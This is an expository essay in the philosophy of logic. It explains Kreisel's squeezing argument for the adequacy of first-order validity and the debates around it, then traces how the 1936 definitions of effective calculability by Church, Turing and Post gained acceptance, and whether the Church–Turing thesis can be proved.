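The informal notion of logical validity had no definition to reason from either. In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel nonetheless argued that, at least within first-order logic, the standard formal definition covers exactly the cases that are valid in the informal sense. His reasoning, now called a squeezing argument, combines one theorem with two judgments about the informal notion. Most of the later debate is about what those judgments assume.

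### Three notions of validity

Informally, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises whatever the non-logical words mean. The logical words are "every", "some", "not", "and", "if" and a few others. If Ann is a doctor and every doctor is tired, it follows that Ann is tired. This would still follow if "doctor" meant "whale", "tired" meant "green" and "Ann" were the name of a bicycle. But if some doctors are tired and some of the tired are rich, it does not follow that some doctors are rich, even if some of them are. If the words are instead about the natural numbers, and "doctor" means "even", "tired" means "less than 10" and "rich" means "odd", both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

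One formal counterpart of this notion is derivability. A proof system is a fixed list of rules for moving from sentences of one shape to sentences of another, so anyone can check each step without knowing what the sentences are about. With D for "doctor", T for "tired" and a for Ann, the valid argument has this derivation:

1. ∀x(Dx → Tx), a premise.
2. Da, a premise.
3. Da → Ta, from line 1, because what holds of everything holds of Ann.
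4. Ta, from lines 2 and 3, by the rule that leads from A and A → B to B.

The other counterpart comes from Tarski's work in the 1930s. A model consists of a set of objects, called the domain, and an interpretation of the non-logical words, which assigns an object in the domain to each name and a set of such objects to each simple predicate. An argument is valid in this sense if its conclusion is true in every model where all its premises are true. The even and odd numbers above form a countermodel, a model where the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

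Derivability and truth in every model both look quite different from the informal notion of validity, since the first is about manipulating symbols and the second about sets. They also look different from each other, because a derivation is a single finite object, whereas truth in every model concerns an unlimited range of structures, many of them infinite.

### Kreisel's argument

Kreisel presented his argument at a conference in London in July 1965, which Carnap and Tarski also attended. Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, reconstruct it from the four places where he set it out. He dealt with single sentences, which are valid if they are true whatever their non-logical words mean. This covers arguments with finitely many premises too, because the argument from A and B to C is valid exactly when the sentence "if A and B, then C" is valid. For sentences of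 first-order logic, he made three claims:

1. If a sentence is derivable, it is informally valid.
2. If a sentence is informally valid, it is true in every model.
3. If a sentence is true in every model, it is derivable.

Anyone who accepts all three can go round the circle from each notion to the others, so the three notions have the same extension.

Claim 1 combines a judgment about the informal notion with a little mathematics. The judgment is that each rule leads only from valid sentences to valid sentences, which logicians see by looking at the rules one at a time. The mathematics is an induction on the length of derivations, which extends this to everything derivable. Kreisel pointed out that when logicians accepted the rules Gottlob Frege published in 1879, they had forgotten Bernard Bolzano's early set-theoretic definition of consequence, and Tarski had not yet rediscovered it. They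 must therefore have been judging the rules by an informal notion.

Claim 2 is also a judgment. If a sentence is false in some model, that model gives the non-logical words a reading that makes the sentence false, so the sentence is not true under all readings of those words. Kreisel thought that people accept this once they take for granted that logic applies to mathematical structures.

Claim 3 is Gödel's completeness theorem, which he proved in his 1929 dissertation. It does not conflict with his incompleteness theorem of 1931, because it is about sentences that are true in every model, while the incompleteness theorem is about sentences that are true of one particular structure, the natural numbers.

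Kreisel explained informal validity as truth in all structures, but the domain of a model has to be a set. Set theorists make claims about all sets, and no set contains all sets, so the interpretation they intend is not a model in the technical sense. A sentence might conceivably be true in every model yet false of the universe of sets, and the definition of validity as truth in every model would then be too broad. The squeezing argument rules this out for first-order sentences. If such a sentence is true in every model, it has a derivation, and every derivable sentence is true in all structures, whether or not their domains are sets.

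Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives a version that assumes even less. He replaces truth in every model with truth in every model whose domain is the natural numbers. Someone who distrusts set theory's vast hierarchies can still agree that a sentence is not valid if it comes out false when read as a claim about numbers. A stronger form of the completeness theorem shows that any sentence true in all these models is derivable. This form requires a language without an identity sign. With one, "there are at least two things" is true whenever the domain is the natural numbers, but it is not a logical truth.

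Proving the completeness theorem also requires only weak assumptions. Harvey Friedman showed in the 1970s that it can be proved in a theory whose main assumption about infinite objects is that any infinite tree with at most two branches at each fork contains an infinite path. Kreisel thought this mattered, because the squeezing argument would have been much less conclusive if the theorem had relied on disputed assumptions about enormous infinite sets.

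We learn from the result that every valid first-order argument has a finite proof, so listing all possible derivations one after another will eventually produce that proof. Nobody could have known this from the informal notion alone. Kreisel said that we know more about informal validity, which he writes as *Val*, once we have related it to the formal notions, but "that doesn't mean that *Val* was vague before". If he is right, validity is a counterexample to the strong reading of the paradox, on which a formal concept can be informative only if its extension differs from that of the informal one.

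The logician Volker Halbach, by contrast, thinks an adequate analysis of validity should be obviously adequate, without an ingenious proof. Dean and Kurokawa reply that Kreisel asked for a proof because the agreement between the formal definition and the informal concept is not obvious. Halbach's standard would bring the paradox back, since people learn little about a concept from a definition whose adequacy is obvious to them from the start.

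### Second-order logic

Second-order logic lets sentences generalize over properties as well as objects. This lets it state induction for all properties in one sentence, so the axioms of arithmetic are finite in number and can be joined into a single sentence P. Dedekind showed that P has only one model up to relabelling, so a sentence A of arithmetic is true of the natural numbers exactly when "if P, then A" is true in every model.

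Suppose that second-order logic had a proof system in which all and only the sentences true in every model were derivable. A machine could then list all the truths of arithmetic by listing the system's derivations and picking out those that end in a sentence of the form "if P, then A". Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no machine can do that, so no such proof system exists. Claims 1 and 2 may still be plausible for second-order sentences, but they show only that informal validity lies somewhere between derivability in a given system and truth in every model, which do not coincide.

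Philosophers disagree about where in the gap it lies. One sentence they argue about expresses the continuum hypothesis, the conjecture that no infinite set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Because second-order logic can state the hypothesis in purely logical vocabulary, the model definition makes either it or its negation a logical truth, depending on how many real numbers there are. To many people, that looks like overgeneration. Kreisel himself used second-order logic to argue that the hypothesis has a definite truth value, though nobody knows which.

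Others conclude that the proof systems are at fault because they miss logical truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Truth*, neither side has a fully convincing argument. Incompleteness shows only that each sound proof system misses some valid sentence, which another sound system can derive by taking it as an axiom. Some philosophers also deny that generalizing over properties is part of logic. If they are right, the gap has no bearing on logical validity.

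### Etchemendy's charge

In *The Concept of Logical Consequence* (1990), John Etchemendy argued that Tarski's definition does not capture the intuitive notion. On his reading, the definition makes an argument valid if all arguments of the same form happen to preserve truth. But if the only way to find this out were to check whether the premises and conclusion of each of those arguments were true, nobody could come to know the conclusion by way of the premises. Etchemendy concluded that the argument would then not be logically valid, because a valid argument must come with some independent guarantee that its conclusion is true if its premises are.

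He also argued that whether the definition gives the right answers depends on how many things exist. Let "before" be any relation such that nothing is before itself, and such that if x is before y and y is before z, then x is before z. In a finite domain, some object must have nothing before it. Otherwise one could keep going back and would eventually return to an object already visited, which would then be before itself. If only finitely many things existed, the claim that some object has nothing before it would therefore be true for every such relation in every model, and the definition would count it as a logical truth. It isn't one, because it fails for the integers, where every integer has a smaller one before it. But it seems odd that whether something is a logical truth should depend on how many things there are.

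Etchemendy accepts that Kreisel's reasoning, suitably adapted, shows that the definition does not overgenerate in first-order logic. He is less satisfied that it does not undergenerate. "Every number is F" seems to follow from "0 is F", "1 is F", "2 is F" and so on through all the numbers, but the inference fails in first-order models that contain non-standard numbers. Kreisel could answer that the inference depends on the meaning of "number", which is not a logical word.

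The worry about guarantees is harder to answer by comparing extensions, because it is about the concept rather than its cases. Dean and Kurokawa suggest the completeness theorem can answer it too. If a first-order sentence is true in every model, it has a proof, and anyone who follows the proof has a guarantee that the sentence is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reply, that a good mathematical characterization need not be an analysis of the concept. The mathematical definition of a computable function is about arithmetic and does not mention what anyone could do, but most people think it is a good definition. This reply is sufficient for those who see formalization as explication, because Carnap never required the formal concept to have the same meaning as the informal one.

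Stewart Shapiro replied that Etchemendy never says what the intuitive notion is. Bianchetti (2011) similarly argues that Etchemendy tacitly assumes intuition grasps a single determinate notion, whereas people have only a practice of using valid arguments, which they can legitimately describe in more than one way. In later work Etchemendy did list kinds of reasoning that he wants the notion to cover, including reasoning about necessity, about knowledge, and with diagrams. The list explains why first-order logic seems narrow to him, but examples do not determine a set of valid arguments against which to test a definition. Tarski had never promised to match such a notion. In a 1936 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, he warned that every precise definition of consequence "will show arbitrary features to a greater or less degree".

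### Sharpening the notion first

If the everyday notion of validity is as unsettled as Tarski thought, it is unclear what notion Kreisel squeezed. The philosopher Hartry Field, who introduced the phrase "squeezing argument", described the result as showing that intuitive validity coincides with model-theoretic validity. Smith objects that no intuitive notion is definite enough for that. Under the standard rules of logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so "it is raining and it is not raining" entails that the moon is made of cheese. Many people feel that a conclusion should have something to do with its premises, and relevance logicians have built systems that reflect this view. Another unclear case is the argument that a cup contains H₂O because it contains water. If water could not have been anything else, the premise cannot be true without the conclusion, yet it is unclear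 whether ordinary people would call the argument valid.

Smith therefore distinguishes three levels. People begin with a jumble of ideas about what follows from what. They then sharpen these into an informal notion of validity in virtue of form, for instance by deciding that only the logical words keep their meaning and that relevance does not count. The third level consists of the formal definitions. The squeezing argument connects the sharpened notion to these definitions, and it requires surprisingly little sharpening. For example, nobody has to decide how large a domain may be, because the extension is fixed without that decision.

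There are two main replies. Bezerra (2025), in *Logics, Interpretations and Informal Rigor*, grants that the notion Kreisel squeezed is highly theorized, but dismisses the complaint that it is not the intuitive one, because nobody knows what intuitive validity is. This also counts against Field, since nobody can claim to have captured a notion without knowing what it is. The other reply is historical. According to Dean and Kurokawa, Kreisel was interested in the notion that mathematicians had used since at least the mid-nineteenth century, and he took them to agree about which inferences are valid. On this account, mathematicians had already done most of the sharpening in their own practice, so Kreisel didn't invent the notion to fit the theorem.

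The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer and his followers, the intuitionists, however, reject the rule that every statement is either true or false. Kreisel accepted that they have a separate concept of validity, which deserves its own analysis. The logician Stephen Read pointed out that people who accept the rules of another logic, and have a completeness theorem for it, can use the same argument to support it. The squeezing argument therefore cannot settle which logic is right, because each side puts its own rules into claim 1.

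More than one informal notion can also fit the same formal definition. Shapiro described two such notions of validity for natural language. An argument is valid in what he called the blended sense if the meaning of the logical words makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is valid in the deductive sense if a chain of legitimate steps leads from the premises to the conclusion without gaps. Squeezing arguments can show that both notions have the same extension as first-order validity, although the first is about truth and the second about proof. Bezerra and Venturi (2021), in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions*, conclude that a squeeze does not single out one informal notion of validity. Bezerra adds that each informal notion still belongs to only one logic, if the method works. This follows because two formal definitions that coincide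 with the same notion also coincide with each other.

The formalization lost part of everyday validity when people set relevance aside and decided to ignore the meaning of words like "water". The next step, from this sharpened notion to the definition in terms of models, lost nothing, at least in first-order logic. A defender of the paradox could say that the trade between similarity and usefulness took place in the earlier step, and for everyday validity that seems right.

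### Informal rigour

Kreisel offered the squeeze as one example of a broader method, which he called informal rigour and compared to proof in philosophy. He described formal rigour as laying down rules and checking that a derivation follows them, which does not help in choosing the rules. Informal rigour is supposed to help with that choice by starting from intuitive notions, removing their doubtful properties, and using their evident ones to decide as many open questions as possible. Carnap had refused to ask whether an explicatum is correct, but Kreisel thought the question often had an answer that nobody had yet worked out.

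Dean and Kurokawa break the method into stages. One begins with the principles that people already accept about an informal concept and looks for further ones, sometimes by introducing new concepts. One then adds an ordinary mathematical theory and tries to derive either the answer to an open question or an exact definition of the concept. For validity, they do this explicitly by adding claims 1 and 2 as axioms to the weak theory that proves the completeness theorem, and the conclusion follows by a short derivation. The enlarged theory proves no new theorems in the old mathematical language, so the two claims bring in no hidden mathematics. *Prawitz's semantics and Walton's argument schemes* offers a looser reading, on which informal rigour is a back-and-forth where formal results refine people's intuitive ideas and those ideas improve the formal systems. On this reading, informal rigour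 is close to the reflective equilibrium that Brun recommends for explication.

### When a squeeze is possible

In its general form, the argument puts an informal concept C between two exact ones, a narrow concept N and a wide concept W:

1. Everything that is N is C (a judgment).
2. Everything that is C is W (a judgment).
3. Everything that is W is N (a theorem).

Therefore all three concepts have the same extension. For validity, N is derivability and W is truth in every model.

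Most concepts satisfy the first two conditions for some choice of N and W. In Smith's example, every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet. But many men are between five and seven feet, so N and W cannot be proved equivalent. It is rare for N and W to differ enough for both judgments to be safe and yet provably have the same extension. Both judgments must also concern the same notion. If someone judged the rules of inference by one standard of validity and the models by another, the two judgments would not combine into a single argument.

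Whether the whole argument then amounts to a proof is disputed. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, held that only the reasoning about exact concepts is mathematical, and that relating them to the informal concept takes a further, non-mathematical affirmation. Heck (2016), in a reply under the same title, saw no reason why arguments for the first two steps could not be mathematical, given a clear enough grasp of the concept, since mathematicians proved facts about continuity long before anyone had defined it rigorously. Heck allowed that the concept might need some cleaning up first, which is also Smith's condition.

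Logicians have proposed squeezes for other concepts too, including computability. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis about feasible computation is another candidate, and it shows how much a squeeze depends on cleaning up the informal concept. If polynomial time is the narrow concept, the first judgment fails, because an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but isn't feasible. A squeeze would first have to replace feasibility with a notion that ignores the size of the exponent.

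## Effective calculability: how the 1936 definitions won acceptance

Listing derivations one after another will eventually produce a proof of any valid first-order sentence. If the sentence is not valid, the search goes on forever without showing that no proof exists. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert and his colleagues at Göttingen wanted a method that would always finish and answer yes or no. They called the task the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem", and in 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described it as the main problem of mathematical logic. They expected it to have a solution. In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church and the English mathematician Alan Turing independently showed that it has none. To do this, they first had to define what counts as a method.

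Mathematicians had long managed without a definition of an algorithm. Stephen Kleene, Church's student, points out in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981) that they had used algorithms since antiquity, for example in Euclid's *Elements*. Showing that a method exists only requires producing one that other people can see works, but showing that none exists requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

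Effective calculability is the informal notion of what a person could compute by following fixed rules, with no limit on time or paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for an effective method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it produces the result in finitely many steps if nobody makes a mistake, a person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, and it requires no insight or ingenuity. These conditions are clear enough for recognizing a method, but "no ingenuity" is too vague to support a proof about all methods.

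Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, treated a question with infinitely many instances as a function. One such question is for which exponents n there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Solving this problem means finding an effectively calculable function f such that f(n) = 2 exactly when such numbers exist. Church remarked that the problem would be trivial without the words "effectively calculable". One could define f(n) as 2 if the numbers exist and 1 if they do not, which gives a function but does not help anyone find its values.

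### The list that leaves something out

In 1931 Gödel had used a class of functions that could have served as a definition of effective calculability. He called them "recursive", but logicians now follow Kleene in calling them primitive recursive. The class starts with zero, the successor function S and the functions that pick out one of their arguments. New functions come from putting one function inside another, and from recursion, which gives a value at 0 and a rule for getting from the value at n to the value at n + 1. Addition is primitive recursive because the two rules that define it, a + 0 = a and a + Sb = S(a + b), have this form. Multiplication is then defined by a × 0 = 0 and a × Sb = (a × b) + a, and powers come from multiplication in the same way. Anyone can calculate the values of such a function by starting at 0 and working upwards.

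Nearly every function in ordinary number theory is primitive recursive, but some calculable functions are not. One can show this by constructing an exception:

1. Each primitive recursive function has a definition, which is a finite string of symbols. Write out all strings in order of length, and alphabetically within each length, and cross out those that do not define a function of one number. This takes only routine checking and leaves a list f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on.
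2. Define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.
3. The function g is calculable. To find g(n), go to the nth definition on the list, use it to calculate the value at n, and add 1.
4. But g is not on the list. If it were fₖ for some k, then g(k) would equal fₖ(k), but by definition it equals fₖ(k) + 1.

Suppose the list begins with f₀(n) = 0, f₁(n) = n + 1 and f₂(n) = n². Then g(0) = 1, g(1) = 3 and g(2) = 5, so g differs from f₀ at 0, from f₁ at 1 and from f₂ at 2. If each function's values fill one row of a table, g's values come from adding 1 to the entries on the diagonal, which is why logicians call this a diagonal argument.

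Ackermann had published a less artificial exception in 1928. Multiplication is repeated addition, taking powers is repeated multiplication, and repeating powers gives the next operation in the sequence. Applied to 3 and 3, addition gives 6, multiplication gives 9, taking powers gives 27, and repeating powers gives 7,625,597,484,987. Each operation in the sequence is primitive recursive, but a function that takes the position in the sequence as one of its arguments eventually grows faster than any primitive recursive function.

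Adding g to the list doesn't help, because the extended list has its own diagonal function. The argument works whenever there is a method for producing the list and every function on it is guaranteed to have a value for every n. Any exact definition of calculability might seem to meet both conditions, in which case it would leave out some calculable function.

### Why the trick fails against Turing machines

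A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions. It computes a function if, whenever it starts with a number n on its tape, it eventually stops with the function's value at n. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, showed how to code each table as a whole number, so the tables can be listed. For example, a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately has a 47-digit number beginning with 3133253117.

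The difference is that some machines never stop. Let fₙ be the function that machine n computes, which may have no value for some inputs, and define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 as before. Turing had described a universal machine that can imitate any other, so some machine on the list, say machine k, computes g. Given n, it looks up the table of machine n, imitates that machine on the input n, and adds 1 if the imitation stops. If g(k) had a value, it would equal fₖ(k) + 1, which is g(k) + 1, and that is impossible. Therefore g(k) has no value. When machine k is given its own number, it begins to imitate itself and never stops. So g is on the list, and there is no contradiction.

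Repairing the argument would require crossing out every machine that fails to stop on some input. The remaining machines do form a list, and no machine computes its diagonal function. But this function would be a counterexample only if a person could calculate it, which would take a method for deciding which machines to cross out. Turing proved that no machine can decide this. His own machines print endless decimals, so the ones to cross out are those that stop producing digits, but the difficulty is the same. He allowed that people might work out any given number of figures of the sequence that records which machines keep producing digits, though not "by a uniform process". After a while they would need an essentially new method to continue.

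Kleene tried to refute Church's definition with a diagonal argument, saw why it would not work, and became a supporter overnight. In 1946 Gödel called it a kind of miracle that the diagonal procedure does not lead outside the defined notion. But the failure of the diagonal argument does not prove that the definition covers every calculable function. If someone had a method for telling which machines halt on every input, a task no Turing machine can do, the argument would produce a calculable function that is not Turing-computable.

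### Church's proposal

Church's definition came from a system of logic he designed in the early 1930s, not from asking what people do when they calculate. The system had a notation for functions, in which λx[x⁴ + 3x² + 2] stands for the function that turns x into x⁴ + 3x² + 2. Applying it to 2 means substituting 2 for x, which gives 2⁴ + 3(2²) + 2 = 30. Church also used the notation to represent numbers, writing 2 as λfx·f(f(x)), "apply f twice", and 3 as λfx·f(f(f(x))). A function is λ-definable if some formula in this notation, applied to the formula for any number n, can be turned by repeated substitution into the formula for the function's value at n. Church, Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser found that they could λ-define every calculable function they could think of. Kleene recalls that no one had guessed beforehand how rich the notation was.

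Church's other definition came from Gödel, who had partly taken it from Jacques Herbrand. A function is recursive in this wider sense if there is a finite set of equations from which one can derive exactly one value for each input by replacing variables with numerals and terms with equal terms. The equations may have any form, so Ackermann's function is included. Kleene and Church proved that the recursive functions are exactly the λ-definable ones, and Church proposed that these are the effectively calculable functions.

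Church defended the proposal as far as he thought one could defend "the selection of a formal definition to correspond to an intuitive notion". Every recursive function has an algorithm, because one can derive equations from the given set, one after another, until the equation with the function's value appears. For the converse, Church described an algorithm as a method that produces a sequence of expressions, each effectively calculable from the earlier ones. He could prove that the whole function is recursive if each step is, but this assumes for single steps what he wanted to establish for whole calculations. He admitted in a footnote that without some such assumption it was hard to see how "algorithm" could have any exact meaning. De Mol (2013), in *Generating, solving and the mathematics of Homo Sapiens*, calls the argument circular. It does accomplish something, because the steps of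 real algorithms are simpler than the algorithms themselves, but Church gave no reason why every step must be recursive.

In a letter to Kleene of November 1935, Church reported that Gödel regarded the proposal to define effective calculability by λ-definability as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel had no preferred definition of his own. He had presented the wider notion of recursion in lectures at Princeton in 1934, but said decades later that at the time he was not at all convinced that it covered every possible recursion. He suggested to Church that one might state the generally accepted properties of effective calculability as axioms and work from them, but he did not carry this out.

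### Post's working hypothesis

In *Finite Combinatory Processes* (1936), Emil Post objected to calling the proposal a definition. He had been thinking about the problem for longer than Church or Turing. According to De Mol, he arrived at a thesis much like Church's in 1921, after working with simple rules for rewriting strings. One rule, for strings of 0s and 1s, deletes the first three symbols and adds 00 to the end if the first symbol was 0, or 1101 if it was 1. Applying it four times to 110111010000 gives the same string back. Post could not find a general way to predict what the rule would do to other strings, and as of 2013 nobody else had either. He concluded that some problems were absolutely unsolvable, but published nothing about this for about twenty years. He knew that his thesis would not convince people who lacked his experience with these systems, and he thought it needed an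 analysis of all the ways the human mind can set up finite processes.

Emil Post's 1936 paper describes a worker who moves along an endless row of boxes. The worker can mark the box they are in, erase the mark, move one box right or left, and check whether the box has a mark. A numbered list of directions determines what to do next. Post wrote this independently of Turing, but his worker is almost the same as Turing's machine. He expected what the worker can solve to match recursiveness, and planned to describe wider and wider kinds of worker and show that each reduces to the first. Until then, he considered Church's identification a working hypothesis, which would become a natural law if his programme succeeded. Presenting it as a definition, he wrote, "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

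Church's wording is close to Carnap's later view that a formal definition can be satisfactory but not correct. But if Church had only decided to use the words "effectively calculable" for recursive functions, his result would show only that no recursive function solves the *Entscheidungsproblem*, not that the problem is unsolvable. Post made this point when he wrote that only a natural law could turn the theorems of Gödel and Church into conclusions about all symbolic logics and all methods of solving problems. Similarity to the informal concept therefore matters more here than it did for the zoologists' *Piscis*. Zoologists can leave whales out of their concept without drawing false conclusions about whales, but a definition of "method" that leaves some methods out might exclude the one someone was looking for.

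### Turing's human computer

In 1936 a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing asked what such a person can do while computing a number, starting from the premise that human memory is limited. He built each of the person's limits into his machine.

The person writes symbols on squared paper, as in a child's arithmetic book. Using both dimensions of the page is convenient but never necessary, so the paper can be a tape one square wide.

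There are only finitely many symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ so little that no one could tell them apart. This limit hardly restricts the person, who can use a sequence of symbols where one is not enough, as we do when we write 17. The machine has a finite alphabet and puts one symbol in each square.

A person computing on squared paper can take in only a limited number of squares at one moment. In Turing's example, most people have to count the digits to tell whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. His machine likewise scans a fixed number of squares, and he showed that scanning one at a time is enough.

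The person's next step also depends on their state of mind, and Turing assumed that finitely many such states are enough. He argued that if there were infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the person would confuse them. Someone who needs to remember more can write it down. The machine therefore has finitely many internal states.

Turing divided a person's computation into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In each operation, the person changes at most one symbol or looks at a square within a fixed distance of those they were looking at, and may also change their state of mind. Turing accepted that a person can also go straight to a distant square if it has a special mark, but only when there are few marks. If a long paper refers to Theorem 157767733443477, the reader has to compare its number with others figure by figure, which takes many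 steps. Turing's machine writes one symbol and moves one square at a time.

When a person computes by following instructions without using ingenuity, the symbols they see and their state of mind together determine the next operation. A Turing machine's table likewise gives the next operation for each combination of scanned symbol and internal state.

Adding 1 to a number in binary notation shows how this works. The person starts at the right-hand end with "carry one" in mind. If the digit is 1, they write 0 and move left, still carrying. If the digit is 0 or the square is blank, they write 1 and stop. Starting from 1011, which is eleven, they get 1010, then 1000, then 1100, which is twelve. A machine can do the same for a number of any length with one internal state and three instructions.

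Turing also offered a way to do without states of mind. The person calculating could stop after every step, leave a note explaining how to go on, and forget everything. When they return, they need only the note and the symbols on the tape to do one more step and write the next note. The calculation therefore depends only on finitely many written symbols, and we can see this without counting states of mind.

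Turing did not claim this was a mathematical proof. He thought all such arguments are in the end "appeals to intuition". He supported his own with a sketch of a proof that his machines compute the same functions as Church's λ-calculus, and with a list of numbers the machines can compute, including π, e and all real algebraic numbers.

### What changed Gödel's mind

Church wrote in a review of Turing's paper that the identification of the new definition with effectiveness in the ordinary sense was "evident immediately". Gödel later called Turing's analysis "most satisfactory" and said it had established the right definition beyond any doubt. Kleene concluded that Gödel apparently accepted Church's thesis only after seeing Turing's formulation.

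The two definitions pick out the same functions, so Turing did not persuade Gödel by getting more cases right. As De Mol explains, Church had a formalism first and later saw that it might be strong enough to capture every calculable function, whereas Turing began with a person computing and derived his formalism from that. Turing also gave a reason, missing from Church's argument, to think that each step is simple enough for a machine. Someone who doubts his conclusion can examine the limits he sets on a person computing and say which ones a person could exceed. The λ-calculus has no such limits to dispute, because it was never meant to describe how anyone computes.

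Gödel went further than this argument requires. He told the logician Hao Wang that the sharp concept of a mechanical procedure had been there all along, but that people had not perceived it sharply before Turing. Kreisel thought of validity in the same way. But one can find Turing's analysis convincing without accepting Gödel's view. Perhaps Turing made the concept more definite by deciding what to ignore, and did it so naturally that people no longer notice the decisions.

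### How good the evidence is

The agreement between different definitions impressed people from the start. Church thought it counted in his favour that two "widely different" and equally natural definitions were equivalent, and logicians and computer scientists have since added many more equivalent definitions. The early definitions were not all independent, since Church, Kleene and Gödel talked to each other at Princeton, but Turing and Post reached almost the same machine separately.

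Agreement between definitions is not enough to show that they capture calculability, because they can all leave out the same calculable functions. The primitive recursive functions, for example, are exactly those that a computer program can compute if it must fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop begins. This definition looks nothing like Gödel's, yet the two are equivalent, and both leave out Ackermann's function, which is calculable. The 1936 definitions differ in that attempts to go beyond them have led back to the same class of functions. Church showed this for functions whose values one can prove in a system of symbolic logic, provided that the system's rules are themselves recursive. Gödel noticed in 1936 that a stronger formal system of the kind he studied proves more theorems but does not make more functions calculable. He later said that Turing's work had given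 the first "absolute" definition of an interesting epistemological notion, meaning one that does not depend on the choice of formal system.

After ninety years there is also no accepted counterexample. Whenever people have agreed that some rule lets a person calculate a function, someone has turned the rule into a program. This is the kind of verification Post asked for, though no finite number of successes rules out a future failure. A counterexample is still hard to imagine, because it would need instructions exact enough for a person to follow without thinking but impossible to write as a program.

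The failure of diagonal arguments is evidence only that the definition does not leave out calculable functions. Such arguments could also fail against a definition that admitted far too many functions, so one has to check separately that every function the definition admits is calculable. This is easy to show, because a person can work through a machine's table by rote. The evidence for the Church–Turing thesis is therefore much better than the evidence for most formal definitions, though logicians still dispute whether any of it amounts to a proof.

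### What the definition made provable

The diagonal argument had already shown that some computable functions are not primitive recursive. Once the concept of a method was exact, the same argument could prove that no method solves certain problems. In a modern version of Turing's argument, fₙ(n) is again the result of starting machine n on the number n, if the machine produces a result.

1. Suppose that some machine could decide, for every n, whether machine n stops when started on n. Let h(n) be fₙ(n) + 1 if it stops and 0 if it does not. A machine could then compute h, and h would have a value for every n. Call this machine k. Machine k stops when started on k, so h(k) = fₖ(k) + 1 = h(k) + 1, which is impossible. So no machine can decide this.
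2. For each n, one can write a first-order sentence saying that if a machine follows the table of machine n and starts on n, it eventually stops. One can write it so that it is provable exactly when the machine does stop.
3. A machine that solved the *Entscheidungsproblem* could decide whether each of these sentences is provable, and so whether each machine stops. By step 1, there is no such machine.
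4. By the Church–Turing thesis, a machine can do whatever a person can do by following a method. So there is no method either.

Steps 1 to 3 are mathematics, and only step 4 concerns the informal concept. Church had published the same conclusion a few months before Turing. He had shown that no recursive function determines which formulas of the λ-calculus have a normal form, i.e. can be reduced until no more substitutions are possible. Hilbert and Ackermann had written in their 1928 book that a systematic, computational treatment of logical formulas was to be expected, but they removed the sentence from the 1938 edition. Another of Hilbert's problems was to find a method for telling whether an equation such as x³ + y³ = z³ + 5 has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists.

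### What the idealization leaves out

Turing's human computer can see only a few squares at once and hold only a limited amount in mind, but never dies, runs out of paper or makes a mistake. So the truth-table test for sentences built from "and", "or" and "not" counts as an effective method, although a sentence with 300 variables needs a table with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. Post pointed out that nobody could give his worker infinitely many boxes to mark, and suggested that the directions should include making new boxes when needed.

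These idealizations do not weaken the unsolvability results, because if a person with unlimited time and paper who never makes a mistake cannot decide every case, no real person can either. They do matter for claims that a problem can be solved. A problem that is solvable under the definition may be impossible to solve in practice, which is why computer scientists needed a separate concept of feasible computation.

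The definition also requires only that a suitable program exists, not that anyone knows which program it is. Church's example, whether xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers for a given n, illustrates this. In the 1990s Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, which states that there is no solution if n is greater than 2, so a very short program can give the right answers by returning yes for 1 and 2 and no for every other exponent. That program would have been right in 1936 too, so the function was already effectively calculable by Church's definition, but nobody then could have used the program to answer the question. Church anticipated the objection that an algorithm does not really provide a calculation without a constructive proof that it will eventually produce the value. He answered that a reader who objects in this way should take the words "there exists" in his definition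 in a constructive sense, and he left it to the reader to decide what counts as constructive.

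## Whether the Church–Turing thesis can be proved

Gödel thought Turing had established the thesis beyond any doubt, while Turing thought every argument for it ultimately appealed to intuition. They agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about what kind of claim the thesis is, and therefore about what would establish it.

### Four views of the thesis

Church presented the thesis as a definition, which needs no proof. Post objected that a decision about how to use words cannot show that no method exists for solving a problem.

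Post preferred to call the thesis a hypothesis about what people can do by following rules. Kleene, who named it, also thought it needed evidence, because he considered the informal notion too vague for a proof. Such evidence can mislead. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, point out that the thesis had stood for about seventy years, while Newton's mechanics stood much longer before physicists found it lacking. It is also unclear what observation could refute the thesis. If someone proposed a rule that no machine can follow, logicians would have to decide whether following it takes ingenuity by thinking about the informal notion.

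Others believe the thesis can be proved. The American logician Elliott Mendelson defended this view in 1990, and several people have since offered proofs. Any such proof needs at least one premise about the informal concept, and critics doubt that anyone can establish that premise mathematically.

The thesis can also be read as an explication in Carnap's sense. The philosopher Neil Tennant, for instance, treats Turing's account as an explication notable for its conceptual economy. But Carnap required only that an explication be similar to the informal concept in most cases, while the unsolvability results need a definition that covers every effective method.

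Turing's view does not fit neatly under any of these. In 1954 he discussed a closely related claim, that every systematic method corresponds to a certain kind of puzzle. He wrote that its status is "something between a theorem and a definition", and that propaganda suits it better than proof (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

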